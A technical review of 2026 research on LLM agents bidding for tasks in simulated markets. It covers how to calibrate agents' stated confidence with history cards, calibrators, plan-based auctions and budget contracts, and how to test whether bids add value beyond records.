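A model that receives results after each job can use them to correct its estimate of its own ability. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) studied this in a simulated market called AI-Work. In each round, an agent either bids on up to five jobs or gives up the round's income to train one of its skills. Clients choose agents by price and public reputation. An agent sees its own reputation and results, but not the numbers that represent its skills.

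Chiu and colleagues wrote a prompt that tells an agent to assess its own skills, study its rivals and plan ahead before it acts. GPT-5 agents with this prompt captured an average of 14.3% of all earnings, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5 agents told only to think step by step. The full prompts in the appendix also differ in that only the new one includes a warning that poor work will reduce an agent's pay.

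A more specific test put eight versions of the prompt in the same markets, with different combinations of the three instructions. Versions with the self-assessment instruction averaged a share of 14.8%, compared with 10.2% for those without it. This 4.6-point gain was larger than the gains from the instructions to study rivals (3.0 points) and to plan (2.8 points).

This is evidence that thinking about its own skill can help an agent compete, but weaker evidence that judging that skill accurately helps. Chiu and colleagues varied whether the prompt asked for self-assessment, but did not test whether the resulting estimates matched the hidden skills. They also had a language model score the agents' written reasoning, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the self-assessment score and earnings. They describe this only as an association. An agent that reasons well in general might write better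 self-assessments and set better prices.

In the main experiments, a formula based on the agent's hidden skill number determined each job's result, and the agent did no actual work. The agent could estimate that number only from its reputation and results, which is more like reading a track record than judging whether it can fix an unfamiliar bug. AI-Work may therefore be a fair model of a contractor with a long history of similar jobs, but MarketBench's contractors had no such history unless someone put it in the prompt.

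A larger share of earnings also does not mean a better assignment of work. Shares add up to 100%, so one agent's gain is another's loss. The standard contract also pays the full price however badly the agent performs, so poor work hurts the agent only later, through its reputation. When Chiu and colleagues tied payment to quality in tests across several versions of the market, their average measure of the benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66.

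## 2026: correcting bids before the task is awarded

In follow-up tests to MarketBench, Fradkin and Krishnan gave each contractor the record of past results it had lacked. Other researchers in 2026 corrected the contractor's estimate after it was given, asked for a plan instead of a number, or set spending limits so that cost forecasts mattered less.

### Giving a model its own record

Fradkin and Krishnan wrote a short history card for each model and repair, and placed it before the usual request for a forecast. The card listed the model's success rate on the other repairs in the set, the average chance of success the model had stated for them, and how far its token use had exceeded its forecasts. If at least five of those repairs came from the same software project as the new one, the card also listed separate success figures for that project. Fradkin and Krishnan asked the model to start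 from this record and adjust for the new repair.

| Average over six models | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Actual success rate | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.107 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.1835 | 0.1693 |
| Brier skill | −0.107 | −0.022 |
| Profit per repair in the simulated auction | $0.085 | $0.082 |
| Gap to full-information profit | $0.24 | $0.23 |

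The card improved calibration mainly by correcting the models' average estimates. If each model had used the success rate on its card as its estimate for every repair, the average Brier score would have been 0.169, the same as the models achieved, so their adjustments for individual repairs added nothing on balance. A manager could have reached the same score without the card by adding a fixed correction to each model's original estimates.

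One of the cards, for a repair in the SymPy project, shows the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 81.5% of the other 92 repairs, but its estimates had averaged 76.6%. The gap was wider on the 21 others from SymPy, where it succeeded on 85.7% and estimated 68.0% on average. Both comparisons were reasons to raise the estimate, yet Claude failed this repair, since it succeeded on 75 of the other 92 and its total for all 93 was also 75.

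This explains why profits hardly moved. Models with accurate averages but no ability to tell one repair from another would earn about 9 cents per repair before token costs, close to the published 8.2 cents. The gap between the models' profit and the full-information profit narrowed slightly, but this isn't a sign of better bidding, because both profits fell and the full-information profit fell more.

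The card may have helped more than these averages show. Before the card was introduced, Gemini earned more than half of the six models' combined profit, and its published profit may leave out some penalties. If so, the true starting average was below 8.5 cents.

For the live market, Fradkin and Krishnan used a stricter version. Each contractor had to start from its past success rate, minus any past overconfidence, and could raise that estimate only if it saw direct evidence that the repair was easier than average. On the figures from the 93 repairs, Gemini would start at about 68% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 81%, although they had succeeded equally often. The rule therefore starts a previously overconfident contractor below its actual success rate. That could still be useful in a market where Gemini's aggressive bids had been crowding out better contractors.

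With this rule the market made 28 of 50 repairs, up from 23. But an earlier run without the rule had made 29, so the improvement is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same market. Fradkin and Krishnan also mention later auctions in which the wording of the prompt changed the models' bids more than the payment rule changed the accuracy of the awards. One would expect this if the contractors' main problem is how they judge their own capability.

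### Correcting the number from outside

A manager can also correct the replies, as Jones and colleagues did with their robots' bids, and leave the prompt unchanged. The auction in *Agora* works this way. A planning model splits a question into at most four steps, unless the benchmark already supplies them, and the system auctions each step among the agents. Each agent first states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

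The system can correct the stated confidence twice. The first correction, the static calibrator, comes from a large collection of public test questions with known answers. The researchers grouped these questions by similar wording and fitted a formula for each group that turns stated confidence into a more accurate estimate. The second, the online calibrator, converts that estimate into log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), multiplies this by one number and adds another. As the system works, it adjusts both numbers slightly after each result. If estimates have been too high, the added number may become negative. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds, for example, lowers an estimate of 80% to about 60%.

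The agent with the highest score wins the step:

score = p^γ − β × cost,

where p is the corrected chance of success, γ lies between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the manager cares about cost. Suppose γ is 0.5, so that p^γ is the square root of p:

| | Strong agent | Cheap agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% | 96% |
| Corrected chance of success | 81% | 64% |
| Cost, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
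| Score from stated confidence, β = 0.001 | 0.948 | 0.980 |
| Score from corrected chance, β = 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.800 |
| Score from corrected chance, β = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The correction moves the step from the cheap agent to the strong one. A manager that gives more weight to cost assigns the step back to the cheap agent, but with a realistic estimate of its capability.

This formula bases cost on each agent's token prices and speed, so agents don't have to forecast their spending and can't win a step by underestimating their token use. But the score leaves out differences in token use, so a model with low prices looks cheap even if it needs five times as many tokens as its rival.

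Each of the main tests had a pool of two agents. In these tests β was 0.001, so cost mattered only when the two agents' chances were nearly equal.

| Benchmark | Single-model baseline | Auction, stated confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
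| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

Correction improved the auction on all five benchmarks, but some of the gains over a single model are weak evidence that bidding helps. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point gain from correction is one more problem solved. The researchers also took the AIME baseline from an outside evaluation.

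On MMLU-Pro, splitting questions into steps raised the single model's score from 68.1% to 70.0% without an auction. The auction with the static calibrator alone reached 70.7%, and that 0.7-point gain is small enough to be chance on a test of 2,000 questions. The auction reached 71.9% only when the online calibrator received the correct answers as feedback, which a manager seldom has.

The large gain on SPIQA is more informative. SPIQA requires an agent to find the relevant material in a paper and then reason about it. Grok was better at finding the material, while Qwen more often gave answers that met the strict standard in the table. On the 32% of reasoning tasks that Qwen won, it scored 64.2 against Grok's 53.2, even though Grok's average over all reasoning tasks was higher. The corrected bids therefore picked out tasks that suited Qwen. They were less useful for finding material, where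 the auction gave Grok 81% of the tasks and reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for Grok alone.

The static calibrator had an advantage on SPIQA because its training data included other questions from the same benchmark. Its programming data covered competition problems but no scientific code, and on SciCode the auction beat the single model by only 0.2 points. A manager can therefore expect such a correction to help most on tasks similar to those already on record.

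### Bidding with a plan

A contractor that states only a figure of 85% gives the manager nothing to check. If it instead submits a plan for fixing the date bug, another agent may notice that the plan changes one date parser but overlooks the second. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) built an auction on this idea. Their contractors were four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest cost seven times as much per token as the smallest.

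Each agent writes a short plan. The system estimates the cost by multiplying the agent's token price by the length of its plan, since longer plans tend to lead to longer attempts. To estimate the value, all four agents, including the plan's author, score the plan from 0 to 5. The system adds credit for plans with less predictable wording, which earlier research had linked to more informative reasoning. It weights these terms using training tasks and awards the task to the agent with the lowest cost minus value.

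Before the award becomes final, agents cheaper than the provisional winner may revise their plans. They draw on a memory of earlier winning and losing plans for similar tasks, which helps them write plans that win. The memory does not record whether the winning plan solved the task, so a small agent could learn to write plans the judges prefer without getting better at the work. But in the tests, the success rate rose slightly with the memory, from 66.4% to 67.3% on search tasks and from 59.9% to 61.1% on coding.

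Alazraki and colleagues used 753 search and coding tasks that took people from a few seconds to an hour. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, averaged over tasks.

| | Search: success | Search: price | Coding: success | Coding: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest agent every time | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| Most accurate router that reads only the task | 63.0% | $0.33 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
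| Strategy auction | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |
| Only the other agents mark each plan | 64.1% | $0.21 | 58.8% | $0.26 |
| Each agent marks only its own plan | 63.2% | $0.07 | 48.7% | $0.07 |
| Smallest agent that succeeds, known in advance | 77.9% | $0.07 | 68.4% | $0.08 |

The auction was more accurate and cheaper per token than using the largest agent for every task. Total cost would fall by the same proportion only if the agents used similar numbers of tokens. Collecting the plans and marks took about 1,000 tokens per coding task, less than 1% of all the tokens used.

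When each agent scored only its own plan, the small agents rated their plans highly and won most of the work. On the hardest coding tasks, the success rate fell to 10.4%, compared with 22.8% for the largest agent. This is the harmful case in Fradkin and Krishnan's two-agent market, where the cheap contractor is the overconfident one.

An agent's mark for its own plan still helped when other agents marked the plan too. Leaving out these self-marks lowered performance by 3.2 points on search and 2.3 on coding. Part of that drop may come from having three judges per plan instead of four, because removing one agent from the judging altogether lowered performance by 0.4 to 2.0 points on search and 1.6 to 2.9 on coding. The search result is some evidence that self-marks contain information that the other agents' marks lack. On coding, a self-mark seems to help no more than any other mark.

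The auction's typical error was choosing a larger agent than the task needed. The smallest agent could have completed more than 60% of the search tasks that the auction awarded to the two largest. Such errors waste money but rarely cause a task to fail.

### Mixing a statement with a record

Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, combine an agent's stated confidence with its success rate on the same type of task. A dispatcher hands tasks in turn to three agents. The agent that receives a task states its confidence, and the system computes

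combined confidence = 0.6 × stated confidence + 0.4 × past success rate.

If an agent's combined confidence is below 50%, the system asks the other agents and gives the task to the one with the highest combined confidence. If all the agents are below 50%, they all attempt the task and vote. In one example, a coding agent states 45% confidence for a task on which its record is 27%. Its combined confidence is 38%, so the task goes to a reasoning agent whose combined confidence is 72%.

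After each task, the recorded success rate moves a tenth of the way towards 100% for a success or 0% for a failure, so recent results count most. For example, a rate of 80% rises to 82% after a success and drops to 72% after a failure.

When an agent's stated confidence and its record differ by more than 30 points, the system raises the 50% threshold by a fifth of the difference. But this gives little protection against a very confident agent. An agent that states 95% keeps every task on which its record is above 20%. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro stated 99% on average and succeeded 22% of the time. With those figures, its combined confidence would be 68% and the threshold 65%, so it would keep the task.

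Wang and Shu report 82.4% accuracy on 700 tasks, compared with 77.1% when all three agents attempt every task and vote. Without the stated confidence, accuracy was 78.1%. Stated confidence therefore appears to add 4.3 percentage points to using the records alone, but the records covered only five broad types of task, and more detailed ones might have made it unnecessary. The three agents were copies of GPT-4 with different instructions, GPT-4 wrote the tasks, and Wang and Shu ran each version once.

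A discrepancy in the results is more troubling. When Wang and Shu removed delegation, so that every agent did the tasks it received, accuracy was 77.3%. Their round-robin baseline scored only 61.8%, yet it appears to be the same arrangement, since its agents also take tasks in turn and do them. A 4.3-point difference in the same experiment is weak evidence until someone explains this 15.5-point gap.

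Giving every contractor's statement a weight of 0.6 is also crude, because some deserve more weight than others. Fradkin and Krishnan propose, but have not tested, a scoring rule that would account for this, much as advertising auctions combine a bid with a prediction of the advertisement's relevance. The score could draw on how well a contractor's stated chances of success had matched its results, its reputation for similar tasks, and how often an outside verifier had accepted its work.

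A simple version would estimate the chance of success as

r + k(s − m),

where r is the contractor's past success rate, s the chance it states now, and m the average chance it has stated before. The weight k is the number of points by which its success rate has risen for each point it added to its statement.

This rule gives sensible answers for the three contractors with ten earlier bugs. When C's stated chance of success rose from 40% to 80%, its success rate did too, so k is 1 and the manager uses its bids unchanged. B succeeded every time it stated 95% and never when it stated 85%, so k is 10. With r at 60% and m at 91%, the formula turns B's two bids into 100% and 0%. A has always stated 60%, so its estimate stays at 60%.

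The published Brier scores for GPT-5.2 in MarketBench imply that k is about 0.5. With the average of its estimates corrected, using their variation in full would have scored about the same as ignoring it. The Brier score averages squared errors, so it is a parabola in k, and the best value lies halfway between these two options. GPT-5.2's bids may therefore have contained a little information, which a manager could have used by halving each bid's distance from the average. An estimate of k from ten bugs, or even 93 repairs, is uncertain, and the manager has no estimate for a new contractor.

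### Limits in place of cost forecasts

A manager that cannot trust a contractor's token forecast can limit how much the contractor uses. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes contracts that cap tokens, model calls, revision rounds and time. A separate program tracks usage and stops the agent when it reaches any limit. This adds resource limits to Smith's contract net, which settled who should do a task.

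They tested this on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another running tests and asking for revisions. One version allowed at most three rounds and 50,000 tokens, and its prompts reported how much remained. The other allowed up to six rounds and had no token limit. With the limits, average use fell from 34,606 tokens per problem to 3,461, and the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. That is five fewer solved problems, which could be chance (p = 0.13) or a real loss. If it is real, the extra tokens were worth using only if one more solved problem was worth more than about 436,000 tokens.

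The token limit had no effect in this test because no run reached it. A single run of 50,000 tokens would have made the variance at least three times as large as Ye and Tan report. The saving must have come from fewer rounds and calls, and from prompts that reminded the agents of their budget.

Agents can also exceed such limits, because providers report the number of tokens only after a call is complete. The monitoring program can refuse the next call but can't interrupt one in progress. In another experiment, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the program stopped it.

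A spending limit simplifies the bid because the contractor no longer has to forecast its cost. If the manager will pay for at most 50 cents' worth of tokens, the contractor only needs to estimate its chance of success within that limit. But if it underestimates how many tokens it needs, it will now fail instead of overspending. Because a model's token use varies so much between attempts at the same problem, a limit near the average would cut off many attempts that might have worked.

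For the date bug, a bid of the kind Fradkin and Krishnan suggest, with a chance of success for each budget, might look like this if the contractor spends its whole budget:

| Budget | Stated chance of success | Surplus if the repair is worth $5 | Surplus if it is worth $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 50% | $2.30 | $9.80 |
| $0.50 | 70% | $3.00 | $13.50 |
| $1.50 | 80% | $2.50 | $14.50 |

The manager would choose the middle budget for a $5 repair and the largest for a $20 one. It could not make this choice if the contractor gave only one figure. But such bids require the contractor to state three chances, and Fradkin and Krishnan would leave them until models can judge a single chance reliably.

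A manager can also measure such a schedule itself. Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles at three levels of reasoning effort, with time limits of 30, 60 and 90 seconds. Its success rates were 70%, 76% and 86%, and it ran out of time in 26%, 14% and 10% of runs. If the timed-out runs were counted as failures, the model solved 95%, 88% and 96% of the puzzles it finished. Most of the apparent benefit of more reasoning may therefore come from the extra time. The schedule depends on the exact time limits, so a contractor would have to know them before bidding.

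### Whether a manager with good records needs bids

The history card, the calibrators and the scoring rules all use records to correct bids. If the records are good enough, the manager might as well use them directly. Fradkin and Krishnan consider this objection, noting that there are only a few leading models and that whoever runs them can observe how each performs.

Several results support it. With the card, MarketBench's models scored no better than if they had copied the success rate printed on it. The central router, which chose without bids, did about as well as the market, given the noise. *Agora* adds a cleaner comparison on 500 questions from MuSiQue, which require an agent to combine several facts. All methods chose between the same stored answers from two models, and were scored on overlap with the correct answer. A router that looked up the most similar earlier question scored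 54.1, and the auction with corrected bids scored 54.3. The auction with uncorrected bids scored 51.4, and random choice scored 50.4.

Fradkin and Krishnan reply that a model's performance varies from task to task in ways that nobody can fully predict from its design. Besides the model, an agent includes the scaffold, the tools and whatever data its operator has supplied, and the manager may see none of these. Suppose contractor C's operator repaired a similar date bug last week and kept the notes, or bought tokens at a discount. These facts affect C's chance of success and its cost, but the manager's records cannot contain them yet.

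The strategy auction gives this reply some support, since awards based on plans were better than those made by routers that had learned from earlier results and read only the task. But those routers had little training data, and much of the auction's advantage came from other agents' marks. In MarketBench, Fradkin and Krishnan ran all six models themselves under the same conditions, so bids had no private notes or discounts to reveal. The test therefore could not show whether bids help when operators know things the manager does not.

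An experiment could show whether bids are worth collecting by giving one manager three sets of information about the same tasks. The first would contain only the manager's records of each contractor's scaffold, past spending and results on similar tasks. The second would add the bids, which the manager could weight as heavily as past results justify. The third would contain the records and the same bids, but with each contractor's bids shuffled among the tasks, which preserves the contractor's average bid and removes any information specific to a task. Bids are worth collecting if the real ones lead to better awards than both alternatives, by more than the cost of collecting them.

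The researchers would need to run this test once with a single operator and once with several operators, each with their own tools, notes and prices. If bids help only in the second case, the objection holds for models and the reply holds for agents with different operators. If bids help in neither case, a manager with such records can stop asking for them. Each version would need hundreds of tasks, for the same reason that 50 repairs were too few in the live market.
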